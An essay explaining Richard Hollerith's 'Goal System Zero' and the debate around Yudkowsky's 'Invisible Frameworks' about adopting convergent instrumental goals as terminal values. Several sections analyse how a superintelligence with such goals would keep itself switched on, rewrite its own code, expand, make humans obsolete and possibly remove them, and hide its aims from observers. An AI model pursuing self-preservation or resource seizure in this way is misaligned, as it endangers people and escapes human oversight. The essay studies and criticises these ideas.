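# Richard Hollerith's Goal System Zero and Yudkowsky's "Invisible Frameworks"

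## What Hollerith proposed, and why

Goal System Zero is Richard Hollerith's proposal for what a machine far more capable than people should ultimately try to do. Hollerith, who argued for it for years in blog comments, thought the machine should pursue security, capability and an accurate model of reality for their own sake. He valued human happiness only so far as it was useful for something else. The usual proposals instead centre on human beings, and would have the machine carry out our wishes, make us happy or protect what we care about.

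The idea survives mostly in blog comments, many addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose plans Hollerith opposed. The wording varies from one comment to the next.

### Means and ends

Suppose you want chocolate and plan to drive to the supermarket to get some, so you put your car keys in your pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and you take the keys out again. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives this example. The chocolate is a terminal value, something you want for its own sake. The keys have only instrumental value, which means you want them only as long as they help you get something else.

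Yudkowsky then put the distinction in mathematical form. A utility function, U, is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The agent also has beliefs about how likely each outcome O is if it takes an action A, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

His example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. U assigns no value to penicillin itself, so the wish to give it comes entirely from the probabilities, P. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would lose that wish without any change in what they ultimately care about. Goal System Zero writes into U certain things that agents normally want because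 of P.

Hollerith wanted to put convergent instrumental goals in the machine's utility function. These are means, such as energy or computing power, that are useful for a wide range of terminal values. Yudkowsky instead proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), under which an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

### Who was arguing, and where

Yudkowsky led a project to build a superintelligent machine that would be safe for humanity, at a nonprofit funded by donations. The SL4 mailing list was an early venue for arguments about such machines. In a message there headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Bill Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated any general problem with machines that learn by reinforcement. Yudkowsky and Hollerith argued mainly on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the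 economist Robin Hanson as its primary authors, according to the EA Forum. Hollerith described himself there as "one of the most persistent critics of Eliezer's plans and moral positions".

By 21 August 2007, readers of another blog, Econlib (2007), were quarrelling over one of Hollerith's objections. He had told Yudkowsky that he objected only because the project, if it succeeded, would impose decisions on the entire reachable future with "the same unbendable and irreversible character that physical law now has". One reader called that comment the beginning of the end of his time at Overcoming Bias. Hollerith did not argue for Goal System Zero in the part that the readers quoted, but he later said he had adopted the goal in 1992. The origin of its name appears to be lost.

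On 22 August 2008 Yudkowsky published "Invisible Frameworks" on Overcoming Bias. The post names Roko, a younger commenter, and argues against his Universal Instrumental Values, a proposal to adopt as terminal values what nearly all agents would pursue as means. Readers conflated this proposal with Hollerith's in the comments. One described Roko and Hollerith as people "lost in the wild", and another listed their ideas as synonyms.

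Hollerith answered with two entries on his own blog, and pointed out that he had been thinking about goals of this kind for longer than Roko had. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and started it with his Overcoming Bias posts. Hollerith's comments on those posts are there too, and they contain most of what can now be read of his argument.

### The wording of the goal

The most compact statement of Hollerith's proposal comes from his website. A reader copied it into the discussion under "Invisible Frameworks". This reader disagreed with Roko but found Hollerith's idea very interesting, and did not see why others grouped the two together. The text describes two activities. The first is "increasing the security and the robustness of the goal-implementing process", meaning whatever is pursuing the goal. Hollerith expected this to involve machines leaving Earth in all directions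 at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the ability to perform vast computations. The second is refining the model of reality available to that process. He called this physical research, because physics and cosmology contribute most to the best model we have.

The process's goal is to become a better process for pursuing goals. A newcomer will probably look for a further purpose that all this security and knowledge serves, but Hollerith deliberately didn't include one.

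He gave a longer version when a reader named Robin Powell asked him to explain himself. Take two agents, Hollerith wrote, one that wants to maximize the number of novel experiences in its region of space and one that wants to maximize the number of gold atoms. Their opening moves will be the same:

1. Secure a supply of electricity and whatever else you need to keep functioning.
2. Get control over your own intelligence, which probably means learning to rewrite your own source code reliably.
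3. Survey the other optimizing processes in the vicinity, meaning anything else that steers the world toward goals of its own. Work out what they want, how far it clashes with what you want and how well they can compete with you, and negotiate where you can so that you don't all end up worse off.
4. Check that the model of reality you started with is accurate, then extend it to more distant matters, such as how physics behaves in extreme gravity, or whether its constants are the same ten billion light years away.

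The list only describes what agents with other goals will do. The proposal adds that "everyone should pursue those common instrumental values as an end in themselves."

The word "everyone" shows that Hollerith was recommending an ethic to people as well as a goal for machines. He wanted each agent to maximize the ability of the space, time, matter and energy under its control to supply *itself* with what it needs, to get control over *its own* intelligence, and so on. The intended beneficiary is what the agent controls, which makes this a little different from telling an agent to serve its own interests. An agent that could hand its matter over to a more capable successor would, on this wording, have reason to do so.

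The two versions are roughly consistent. Items 1 to 3 spell out security and capability, and item 4 is the physical research. Hollerith worried that he might have confused readers by mixing his definition of the goal with arguments for it. He was reassured that Michael Vassar, another participant in these debates, had been able to restate Goal System Zero in his own words while probably disagreeing with it.

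### Hollerith's reasons

Hollerith wrote that the usefulness of Goal System Zero for other ends was not a good reason to give it intrinsic value. He said he had brought up the common instrumental values in his answer to Powell only because they made for the shortest explanation he knew, not to argue that whatever nearly every agent wants must be worth wanting. He added that he had left out what convinced him most because Powell had not asked about it. His reasons have to be drawn from comments he wrote on other occasions.

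Several of those comments are about happiness. In a series of posts on fun, Yudkowsky wrote that if all goes well, the question "What is fun?" will determine the shape of a billion galaxies. Hollerith replied that he probably objected to this sentence more than any other Yudkowsky had written lately. "In my view, the greatest evil is the squandering of potential," he wrote, and a billion galaxies given over to fun would squander it just as surely as a billion given over to experiments in pain. Fun would be better only if it were more useful for something other than having experiences. He granted that a person having fun today is probably more useful than a person in pain, though he said he understood the connection poorly. He thought even that would stop mattering after engineered intelligences replaced human beings, because their source code would be proven correct and nobody would need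 to ask what they felt.

Hollerith held himself to the same rule, regarding friendship, love, sex, health, justice and his own survival as means rather than ends. He acknowledged that saying so "handicaps me in the eyes of prospective friends".

Yudkowsky, too, rejected happiness as the only goal. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) he counted art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among his terminal values, none of them strictly reducible to anything else. He did not want to become a pleasure centre in a vat, because that would waste humanity's potential. Hollerith also complained of wasted potential, but he meant nearly the opposite by it. Yudkowsky had in mind a complicated and challenging life that someone lives, while Hollerith's potential did not require anyone to experience anything at all.

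Hollerith also distrusted long lists of terminal values. He suspected that people profess them partly for social advantage. If a man is scrupulous toward a chicken he has never met, prospective friends will expect him to be scrupulous toward them. Advertisers exploit the same tendency when they show brewery workers for whom great-tasting beer is an end in itself. Hollerith appealed instead to Occam's Razor, the principle that a simple system of beliefs is better than a complex one, other things being equal, and he extended it from beliefs about facts to beliefs about values. He argued that nothing counts as evidence for or against a value, so a system of values should not grow more complex as an agent learns about the world.

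I don't think this argument carries much weight.

Scientists trust simple theories because they tend to hold up against new evidence, but Hollerith assumes that we never get evidence about values, so this reason doesn't support choosing a simple goal. Simplicity also doesn't single out his goal, since "maximize gold atoms" is even simpler.

Permanence explains more of the proposal. Hollerith cared about the state in which reality "ends up". The strictest form of his rule appears in a comment under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, very probably by Hollerith (another reader addressed the commenter as Richard): "only causal chains of indefinite length have nonzero intrinsic importance or value". Under this rule, a pleasure or pain that passes without further consequence has no intrinsic importance.

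In a later exchange he put it differently. He was indifferent to impermanent effects, and when he was being careful he used the causal language of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to define what he cared about as terminal effects, meaning effects that cause nothing further. The two formulations don't quite agree, because a causal chain that never ends has no last effect. In a universe that goes on producing consequences forever, nothing would have value under the second.

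One reader in that exchange asked Hollerith to imagine a sound proof that he could have no permanent effect on reality and that everything would eventually end. He had said that he would then have no preferences, but he took this back and said only that he had never thought seriously about what his aims would be in such a case. Another reader, posting as dclayh, borrowed Yudkowsky's objection that every event is permanent, in the sense that it occupies its own region of four-dimensional spacetime. Hollerith replied that physics treats time as special, and that he could in any case state his rule in terms of causes without mentioning time.

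That reply defends the rule against the charge that it is ill-defined, but gives no reason to adopt it, as Hollerith recognized. He told dclayh that he had stopped trying to persuade people, partly because this had led him to hijack conversations on Overcoming Bias, and that he now tried only to explain.

A concern with permanence could lead to Goal System Zero. If only the distant final state matters, and nobody today can foresee it, then it makes sense to survive, become more capable and find out what reality allows. But on this reasoning, security and knowledge are valuable as means to a good final state, and Hollerith's remarks about permanence leave open what would make a final state good. His concern with permanence explains why he would value these means so highly, but not why he wanted them to be the goal itself.

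The remaining influence was the writer John David Garcia. Hollerith credited him with having spent 30 years discussing this ethical system with anyone who seemed sincere about it, and with dozens of insights into how people go wrong when they think about it. He also warned readers about the eccentric scientific opinions in Garcia's book. Most people who professed loyalty to Goal System Zero seemed to him only superficially committed, but he said that Garcia's commitment was strong and deep, as was his own. Hollerith is the source for the claim that the two shared an ethic, and Garcia might have described it differently.

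Hollerith's attachment to Goal System Zero was partly personal. He wrote that adopting the goal in 1992 had helped him with an emotional problem, which he did not specify. After giving up the commitment, he recalled that he had valued his own life only for its usefulness to the goal system.

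## What a machine with this goal would do

The machine would first secure its electricity and hardware so that it stayed switched on, then learn to rewrite its own source code reliably. A careless rewrite could leave it with a different goal, but Hollerith thought the chance of that was extremely small "in any well engineered general intelligence".

Then it would expand from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hollerith listed this step under security, presumably because spreading out makes total destruction less likely. Suppose the machine occupies ten star systems, and each has a one-in-ten chance of destruction over some period. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. They would not be independent if every site shared a flaw in its code or if an enemy could travel just as fast, so the machine would also have to devote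 substantial resources to checking its code and to defence.

The new territory would supply matter and energy for computers, and the computers would help with the physics. A probe sent to check the constants of physics ten billion light years away would take more than ten billion years to arrive, and its report would take at least as long to come back. The machine would never go on to use all this for anything else, which is why Yudkowsky compared Roko's version of the idea to driving a car with no destination.

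### What the specification leaves open

Sooner or later the machine will think of an experiment that might destroy it. An agent that wants gold can decide how much risk to accept for new knowledge by calculating how much gold it expects to make. If the experiment would let it make 10% more gold but carries a 1% risk of destruction, its expected output is 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 times what it would be otherwise, so it runs the experiment. At a 10% risk, the figure is 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, so it doesn't.

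Hollerith's system has no further goal, such as acquiring gold, to determine how the machine should trade security against knowledge. Two programmers could therefore both follow his description faithfully and build machines that behaved very differently. A machine that always put security first would refuse every dangerous experiment, however much it might learn, while one that put knowledge first would risk its existence for a sufficiently interesting result.

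The machine's designers would also have to decide how to measure each quantity. Security could mean the probability of survival, but surviving the next century and surviving the next trillion years call for different precautions. Knowledge is harder to measure. Counting facts would rank a catalogue of every pebble on Mars above a new law of gravity. Hollerith would have preferred the law, but the designers would have to express that preference in a form the machine could compute. Counting correct predictions would not work either, because the machine could raise its score by eliminating whatever is hard to predict, including living things.

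It is also unclear which process the machine should protect. After a few centuries of expansion there would be many machines, each able to rewrite its own code, and signals would take years to travel between them. In the version Hollerith gave Robin Powell, each agent looks after the matter under its own control, so two machines with identical goals could fight over a star. Under the wording on Hollerith's website, they might count as a single process and share the star.

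The copies might not keep the goal, either. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that if no central authority enforced paperclip production, paperclip-making machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would leave more copies and eventually dominate. The same pressure would favour copies of Hollerith's machine that put less energy into cosmology. Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, points out that a single sufficiently powerful agent could direct development however it chose. Hollerith's machine would probably have to do this, over distances that make supervision very slow.

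A deeper problem with "robustness" is that it rules out very little when it is the whole goal. A gold-making process is robust if it will go on making gold after power cuts, attacks and programming errors. More generally, R(G) is the probability that a process keeps pursuing a goal G through such shocks. For an ordinary agent with a goal such as making gold, R(G) is a means to G. Goal System Zero, reduced to its security half, sets G equal to R(G), so the process succeeds if it goes on pursuing its own continued pursuit of that same goal. This isn't a contradiction, but a sealed box that did nothing except repair and guard itself would qualify, and Hollerith plainly had more than that in mind.

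The rest of his description gives the goal content. A machine can check whether it has electricity and control over source code without knowing what they are for. Research isn't circular either, since a model of physics can be right or wrong regardless of the machine's goal. Much of the goal's content comes from this research, so the machine would do physics indefinitely and protect its ability to do so.

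Capability is harder to define. It could mean how well the process would achieve a wide range of other goals if it had them, but then someone has to choose those goals and decide whether skill at making gold counts as much as skill at curing diseases.

### Ten doublings

In this illustration, an agent starts with one unit of resources. In each period it can either double a unit by investing it or spend the unit on what it wants for its own sake. There is time for ten doublings.

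An agent that wants gold does best by waiting to spend. If it spends its one unit immediately, it gets one unit's worth of gold. If it doubles the unit once, spends one of the two and invests the other for the remaining nine periods, it gets 1 + 2⁹ = 513. If it invests everything in all ten periods, its holdings go 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it then spends them all on gold.

A Goal System Zero agent's holdings go through the same numbers. The two agents first act differently after the tenth doubling, when the first agent turns its 1,024 units into gold and the Goal System Zero agent keeps its units and looks for further ways to invest them.

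Someone who watched either agent for all ten periods would learn nothing about which one it was, because every observation would be equally likely with either agent. An observer who began at 50–50 would still be at 50–50 at the end, when the agent would have a thousand times the resources it started with. To tell the agents apart in time, the observer would have to find the goal in the agent's design.

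Without a deadline, a gold agent that didn't mind waiting and could keep doubling its resources forever would always do better by waiting one more period, so it would never make any gold. In practice, a machine can reach only so much matter, so its growth must eventually slow, and the gold agent then starts using its resources to make gold. At the same point, Hollerith's machine has an enormous stock of resources and nothing to do with them except guard them and continue doing physics.

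We might be able to tell real machines apart sooner. A gold maximizer stops studying cosmology once further study would no longer increase its total gold, while Hollerith's machine would continue.

The example also assumes that the machine can get what it wants just as well later as at the start. This is true if it wants gold atoms, but not if it cares about people who are alive now, because it has to keep them alive while it grows. Hollerith thought a machine that wanted lots of happy humans would begin the same way as his. That may be right if it doesn't matter which humans they are, since the machine could make them later. But a machine that cares about the people alive now would start to act differently from Hollerith's as soon as both were strong enough to do without human help.

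### What happens to people

Until then, a Goal System Zero machine would have good reason to look after people, since they run the power stations and build the chips. Hollerith said human experience is relevant only because knowing about it "helps us predict and control the effectiveness and the usefulness of the humans". A miserable technician may do poor work, so the machine would try to keep technicians content, but it would threaten them if that produced better work.

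Once machines can do the technician's job, "the humans are obsolete". Hollerith accepted this without apparent regret, though his comment leaves open whether people would survive. Under his specification, the machine would have reason to get rid of them, because they take up land and energy that could go into computers and probes, and they might build a competing machine.

The machine might still keep a few people to study, because they are part of the reality it is trying to model, although a detailed record might do just as well. If it controlled many stars, it could also preserve all of humanity with a very small share of its resources. But it would need to gain something by doing so, and under Goal System Zero human lives do not count as a gain in themselves.

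### Rival goals and the black holes

One of Hollerith's two blog replies to "Invisible Frameworks" discussed how Goal System Zero would treat rival goal systems, but it appears to be lost. Only the item on his list about surveying and negotiating with competitors remains. The competitors' strength matters because the machine gains nothing by bargaining with someone who can neither help nor harm it. Humanity could probably get reasonable terms at the start. Later, humanity would have little to offer, and the machine would honour the old terms only if breaking them put it at some disadvantage.

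In the 2008 discussion of Roko's proposal, a commenter named Marcello suggested that destroying every agent with different goals would be a useful step for agents in general. Another reader objected that this ignores the resources it would take, and that animals normally have more productive things to do than wage war on their own species. That objection is fair for rivals of similar strength, but less reassuring for a species that the machine could remove with little effort.

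Rivals would also resist conversion. A commenter whom Hollerith addressed as Carl observed that nearly every agent has an instrumental reason to avoid becoming a Goal System Zero agent. A gold maximizer that changed its goal, for example, would make less gold. Hollerith replied that the same is true of CEV and almost every other goal system. He was right that the objection isn't specific to his system, but it still means that his machine couldn't expect to convert other agents just because they had all taken the same first steps.

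Hollerith showed how he ranked some rival goals in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009), which opens a story about human explorers who meet the Babyeaters. This species' idea of goodness is to eat most of its own children, who are conscious and beg for their lives. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he would prefer a universe of paperclips to the Babyeaters, as long as the paperclip-making machine wasn't simulating any conscious beings.

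Hollerith thought the paperclip example left too much hope, because a vast region of paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years. He asked instead about a superintelligence that piled all the matter it could reach into supermassive black holes, from which nothing interesting could ever come unless our model of fundamental reality was badly wrong. Yudkowsky answered that he would "of course" choose the black holes.

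Hollerith had expected this and was shocked anyway. He called the black holes "the most evil end I have been able to imagine", but considered suffering unimportant because it was merely subjective experience. The loss of potential horrified him. He compared suffering to a bad flu that is gone one morning and leaves the future as bright as it was before. The children in the story don't get better, so the comparison holds only for someone who is asking, as Hollerith was, what the universe can still become.

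He didn't object to black holes as such. Turning matter into them can release a great deal of free energy (energy that can do useful work), and he could imagine ends that would justify it. A Goal System Zero machine might therefore build many of the same black holes as power sources and use the energy to become more secure, more capable and better informed.

It is hard to say why that would be so much better by Hollerith's own standard. He described the universe of black holes as a condition of maximum entropy, in which no usable energy is left. Standard cosmology predicts that usable energy will eventually run out anyway. If so, both universes end up without usable energy, and someone who cares only about the final state has little reason to prefer one to the other, unless the machine found a way to avoid that ending through its study of physics.

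Yudkowsky told Hollerith that he was now "officially as weird as a Yudkowskian alien". But a commenter posting as Unknown also preferred the Babyeaters to the black holes, and would even rather have been a Babyeater, so the preference is not unique to Goal System Zero.

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk asked whether Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster, which is roughly the test in CEV. Yudkowsky gave a 95% probability that Hollerith would under a substantial fraction of the reasonable readings of "knew more and thought faster", and perhaps 80% that he would under most of them. Hollerith called it absurd to make up such numbers, and wanted to know what would change his mind.

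Salamon and Rayhawk had little faith in their first impressions about the Babyeaters and the black holes. They thought that Hollerith and Roko were both partly looking for a goal that wasn't arbitrary. They gave perhaps a 10% chance that, if a well-formed goal of that kind exists, some reasonable way of extrapolating human values would lead 95% of people to it.

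## The argument of "Invisible Frameworks"

Roko started from convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring free energy, that a machine would pursue whether its final goal was to make paperclips or paintings. Stephen Omohundro had already described such goals in his paper "Basic AI Drives", and one reader asked whether Roko's Universal Instrumental Values (UIV) were just another name for them. Omohundro was predicting how advanced machines would behave, whereas Roko thought we ought to adopt these instrumental goals as terminal values. According to Yudkowsky, Roko wanted us to get all our terminal values this way.

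He also thought the result was more objective than ordinary human morality. The Pebblesorters, a species Yudkowsky had invented in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, help explain why. They care only about making heaps of the correct size. A heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it evenly. Three thousand years ago their Great Leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers made many more of that size. Over the centuries the educated came to feel that 91 was wrong, which it is, because 91 = 7 × 13. They scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original.

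Roko complained that Yudkowsky's defence of human morality was moral relativism, because a Pebblesorter could make the same argument. Where a human says that sentient lives matter and heaps of pebbles are pointless, a Pebblesorter could say that heaps matter and music is pointless. Roko believed that nobody could make this kind of swap with his own values, because he defined them by their relation to all other values, as whatever you must do first to achieve anything else. Such definitions are common in mathematics and routine in category theory, where Roko said he had always been more at home than in logic.

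### Would everyone press the button?

Yudkowsky first argued that no action is "universal", because whatever a green button does, there is a possible mind whose utility function just says not to press it. He allowed that Roko could instead appeal to a supermajority of possible minds. If you decide how much weight each mind gets, you can probably find buttons that most of them, by weight, would press, such as one labelled "Give me free energy".

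Some of the exceptions are ordinary. A commenter named Tim mentioned an AI whose utility function makes it turn itself off in the year 2100. Such an AI would have no use for indefinite growth. Another reader had told Roko that his values would be useless or even harmful for infinitely many goals, such as preferences about mathematical truths. Infinitely many exceptions don't rule out a supermajority, because their total weight can be very small. If the nth exception gets a weight of 1% × 1/2ⁿ, the weights add up to 1%.

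The weighting is a bigger problem for Roko's claim than the mind that refuses the green button. Roko could favour minds with short programs, or minds that evolution is likely to produce, and he might get different values each time. He wanted a unique set of values, so he would have to explain why one weighting is correct. Yudkowsky mentioned this dependence but did not pursue it.

A commenter in a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, argued that even free energy would not win a supermajority. The example there has two switches, which someone operates one after the other, and the payoffs are amounts of happiness:

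| | B left alone | B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A left alone | +1 | −1 |
| A flipped | +3 | −3 |

Suppose you want as much happiness as possible and will operate both switches. You flip A and leave B alone, which gives +3. Someone who wants as little happiness as possible also flips A, but then flips B, which gives −3. Flipping A gives more power to whoever acts next, and both of you want that power.

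Now suppose the person who hates happiness controls switch A, but you will control B. You will leave B alone whatever happens at A, so the result is +1 if A stays as it is and +3 if it is flipped, and so that person now leaves A alone. Flipping A is a convergent instrumental goal only for someone who expects to make the next decision, or who trusts whoever will.

Another commenter found the distinction interesting but doubted that Roko had intended it. The distinction does not show that most agents would refuse energy for themselves. But Roko had faced the same problem on his own blog, where Carl pointed out that an agent that loves pleasure and an agent that loves suffering each want capabilities for their own side. Roko replied that he had meant agents "each considered in isolation".

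So the agents agree on rather little. Two chess players both want to win, but no position on the board satisfies both of them. Similarly, nearly every agent may want energy for itself even if there is no distribution of energy that nearly all of them want. Roko was looking for values that don't depend on who holds them, and wanting energy for oneself is not such a value.

### Driving without a destination

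Yudkowsky's next objection was that someone who only pressed such buttons would be "constantly losing" their purposes. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the driver gave up on the trip once the chocolate was gone. Driving is useful for getting chocolate, attending dinner parties and even buying and manufacturing more cars. Every intelligent agent finds travel useful. If that is enough to make travel a terminal value, an agent will drive around even when it has no destination.

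Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting expected utility twice. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to you. Driving to the shop gives you a 90% chance of getting some, and waiting for a delivery gives you a 95% chance. Waiting is better, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. Now suppose you also make driving a terminal value worth 0.5. This counts its usefulness twice, because the 0.9 already includes driving's value as a way to get chocolate. Driving now scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so you drive and reduce your chance of getting chocolate.

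Only someone who still wants chocolate can make this mistake. An agent that took all its terminal values from Roko's rule would no longer care about chocolate and would count driving only once. It wouldn't feel that it had lost its purpose, because driving would be its purpose, and a terminal value doesn't need to serve a further one, just as chocolate didn't. So the example of the aimless car gives people with ordinary wishes a good reason not to adopt Roko's values, but it wouldn't persuade an agent that already had them.

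The way such an agent would get there is still odd, because Roko recommends travel for how much it helps with other ends, and an agent that follows his advice completely has no other ends.

Some readers saw nothing strange in wanting a means for its own sake. One wrote that people are curious and that driving is a value in itself until it gets boring. A later commenter pointed out that food, health and social status were originally means from the standpoint of natural selection, but that we now want them for themselves. Both are right about people, but their examples don't help Roko much. Yudkowsky objected to "most agents will do this" as a reason for wanting something, and that isn't why we enjoy food. He did not object to enjoying food or driving.

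Yudkowsky thought Roko had overlooked the aimless driving because of anthropomorphic optimism, the habit of expecting something inhuman to settle on what humans like. Roko proposed attractive candidates such as creativity. Yudkowsky guessed that Roko would reject "drive a car!", but only because it made him uncomfortable and sent him looking for reasons. Roko had no procedure, written down beforehand, that would accept creativity and reject driving a car.

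Marcello proposed a harsher candidate, destroying all agents with different aims, and bet that Roko had never considered it. Another reader thought Roko might endorse it. Whether it qualifies again depends on the weighting, because it depends on how often an agent is strong enough to destroy the others without losing much. If it did qualify, turning it into a terminal value would make matters worse. A paperclip maximizer would call off an attack if it expected to lose more paperclips than it gained, but an agent that valued the destruction itself would still have some reason to attack.

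Roko could answer the complaint about his candidates by writing down a procedure and accepting whatever came out of it, including cars, but that would not answer the objection about aimless driving. Even if every possible mind did press the free-energy button, an agent with only his values would still have nothing to use the energy for. These objections are independent, so Roko would have to answer each one.

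### The heap of 91

Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't need any of them. He supposed that Roko had fixed a weighting over minds and a way of sorting events into categories. The question "How many agents do X?" then has the same answer no matter who works it out. Yudkowsky agreed that Roko's standard is objective in that sense.

But the answer wouldn't change what most minds want. A paperclip maximizer could learn that nearly every agent finds travel useful and still want only paperclips. One reader thought Yudkowsky had settled the matter years earlier when he wrote that being convergent "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system".

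Roko's rule also has a problem when you apply it to itself. Nearly every agent, like the gold maximizer, has reason to keep its present goals, and Omohundro counted this among his drives. "Keep your present values" therefore belongs on Roko's list, which gives anyone who hasn't yet adopted the list a reason not to.

One reader tried to repair the rule by defining a thing as moral if a supermajority of the agents *who accept this definition* consider it moral. Those agents could then never agree to disagree. But suppose a hundred such agents all think torture is moral. Each one finds that the others approve of torture and concludes that it is moral. If all hundred had started out against torture, the same check would have confirmed that view instead. The reader saw this problem and did not endorse the repair.

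A mind's meta-moral framework is the standard by which it decides which arguments should change its values. Suppose a Pebblesorter is admiring a heap of 91 pebbles and someone calls out "13 and 7!" To the Pebblesorter, this is a decisive argument against the heap. You can agree that the multiplication is correct and still not care what happens to the pebbles.

Yudkowsky argued that Roko would immediately ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime, but never asked why anyone should care whether a goal is universally useful. Roko investigated how many agents do X and treated the importance of the answer as obvious. The title "Invisible Frameworks" refers to his failure to notice his own framework, though he could easily see the Pebblesorters' because it differed from his.

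Yudkowsky compared this to Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers that can be used to prove statements such as 2 + 2 = 4. While you use the axioms, you think about numbers and take the axioms for granted. To argue that the axioms are trustworthy, you have to step outside them. Yudkowsky calls one system that does this PA+1, which adds the assumption that anything you can prove in Peano arithmetic is true. But then you are relying on PA+1, and someone can ask why you trust it.

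The comparison is a little loose, because mathematicians can translate statements about proofs in Peano arithmetic into statements about numbers, and so discuss the system from inside. But Kurt Gödel proved that, unless the axioms lead to a contradiction, mathematicians can't use them to prove that they don't. Values raise a similar difficulty. If Roko gave a reason for caring about universality, he would need a standard by which that reason counted, and Yudkowsky held that this need recurs at every level.

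This is hard to dispute as a claim about persuasion. A stroke or a drug might change what you want without involving any standard, but neither gives you a reason. However, the claim applies to everybody, including Yudkowsky, as he acknowledged. It shows that Roko was relying on a framework he had not examined, but does not show whether that framework was bad.

### Why only universality?

Yudkowsky then traced the appeal of universality to an evolved human instinct to think that a valid argument should persuade anyone. When Roko finds a goal attractive because every agent would share it, he is using that instinct. Yudkowsky did not object to using it, but he saw no reason to exclude other human instincts once one was allowed to count.

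Roko had quoted the philosopher William Frankena's list of good things, including life, health, happiness, knowledge and wisdom, and had preferred his own values to it. Yudkowsky replied that the things on the list can be just as objective if you define them precisely. "How much health is in this region here?" has one answer, just as "Is 91 prime?" does. He granted that it takes a human to care about health, but argued that the same is true of universality.

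This argument depends on the one about the heap. If "most agents do X" could move every mind, universality would have an advantage that health lacks. Without that advantage, Roko loses his stated reason for ranking his values above Frankena's. He could still say that he cares more about universality than about health. Yudkowsky would call that the wrong answer, but Roko could no longer present his preference as the objective one.

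Roko replied that Yudkowsky had rigged the test. He reconstructed the reasoning with Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs:

1. A theory is objectively right if and only if every Turing machine agrees with it.
2. There is a Turing machine that answers "I disagree" to everything.
3. Therefore no theory is objectively right.

Roko rejected the definition in the first line. He thought other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", could single out some value systems as special, and he suggested calling these systems "objectively canonical" rather than objectively right.

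He was right that the definition is poor, but Yudkowsky didn't hold it. In an earlier post about dividing a pie, Yudkowsky had denied that "fair" means whatever everyone can be convinced is fair. If five people find a pie and one of them, Dennis, insists that fairness entitles him to all of it, his fair share is still a fifth. A commenter named Caledonian made a complaint like Roko's, that the behaviour of all possible minds has no bearing on morality. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had only been refuting Roko on Roko's own terms.

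That seems correct. If "objective" means that a question has one answer, Roko's values are objective, but so are health and prime heaps. None of them is objective if the word means that every mind would be persuaded. Roko's new word, "canonical", gives him a third possibility, and his values may well be special in the way he described. He would still have to say why anyone should want what is canonical, and any reason he gave would persuade some minds and not others.

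Roko's charge of relativism is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky denied being a relativist "even in the slightest". In his view, "right" refers to what humans are asking about when they ask what they should do. The Pebblesorters are asking about something else, so they don't disagree with us about what is right, just as we don't disagree with them about which numbers are prime. But Roko had noticed that a Pebblesorter could make the same argument with the roles reversed.

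A commenter called komponisto had objected that morality is supposed to settle conflicts between groups such as humans and Pebblesorters. If it can't, the winner will be whoever has the bigger guns or builds AI first. Yudkowsky's account offers no neutral way to settle such a conflict, but Roko's values don't either, since each agent that holds them wants the energy for itself.

### Counting minds

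A later reader was puzzled that Yudkowsky supported coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which consults all of humanity, when he had insisted that a goal can be right even if most minds reject it. The reader wrote that some of the goals a person would have if they knew more and thought better might not be among humanity's, and that some of those might be right. The reader argued that extrapolating one person would be enough if all humans share every right goal, and that if they don't, extrapolating humanity will leave out something right.

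Another reader answered that CEV would exclude a goal only if it conflicted with something that other people wanted more. You would get a candy bar, since nobody minds, but you would not get to kill someone who wants to live. A person who wanted to maximize paperclips would get a limited amount of resources for it, leaving enough for everyone else's houses. The first reader found this helpful but still wanted to know what happens when a right goal conflicts with a wrong one that carries more weight, and the exchange ended without an answer to that question.

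Yudkowsky's other posts suggest two reasons for consulting people without defining right as what they agree on. He wrote that he did "not know perfectly what is right", and someone in that position might trust an extrapolation of billions of people more than an extrapolation of himself. He also counted fairness among human values, and it would hardly be fair for one person to decide the future for everybody. These reasons don't fully resolve the reader's worry, since a fair and usually reliable procedure can still get something wrong.

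Roko also wanted CEV for machines. In the comments, he opposed using any brand new philosophical idea, including his own, to write the goals of a seed AI, an AI that would improve itself. He thought this "far too dangerous" and preferred to encode the values we already have. He was interested in UIV as a way to formalize transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. He thought this might become important if the great changes came slowly and from something other than AI. His proposal was therefore less alarming than the Roko-AI in Yudkowsky's post, which flies starships around with no destination. The argument about frameworks still applies to his proposal, because it concerns reasons for adopting a value, whoever adopts it.

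After thinking it over for a long time, Roko wrote that the criticism was "largely correct", and that finding universality compelling is itself a preference one can reject. He thereby conceded the argument about frameworks, but he did not mention the aimless driving or the choice of creativity. He now called objective morality nonsense. He still thought his work was useful because it spelled out a theme in transhumanist thought, which he called "techno-worship", and so let Yudkowsky's criticism apply to that theme too. He added that the idea of objectively canonical values could probably be saved, "but quite frankly, who cares? Richard Hollerith apparently still does..."

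## Whether the criticism reaches Goal System Zero

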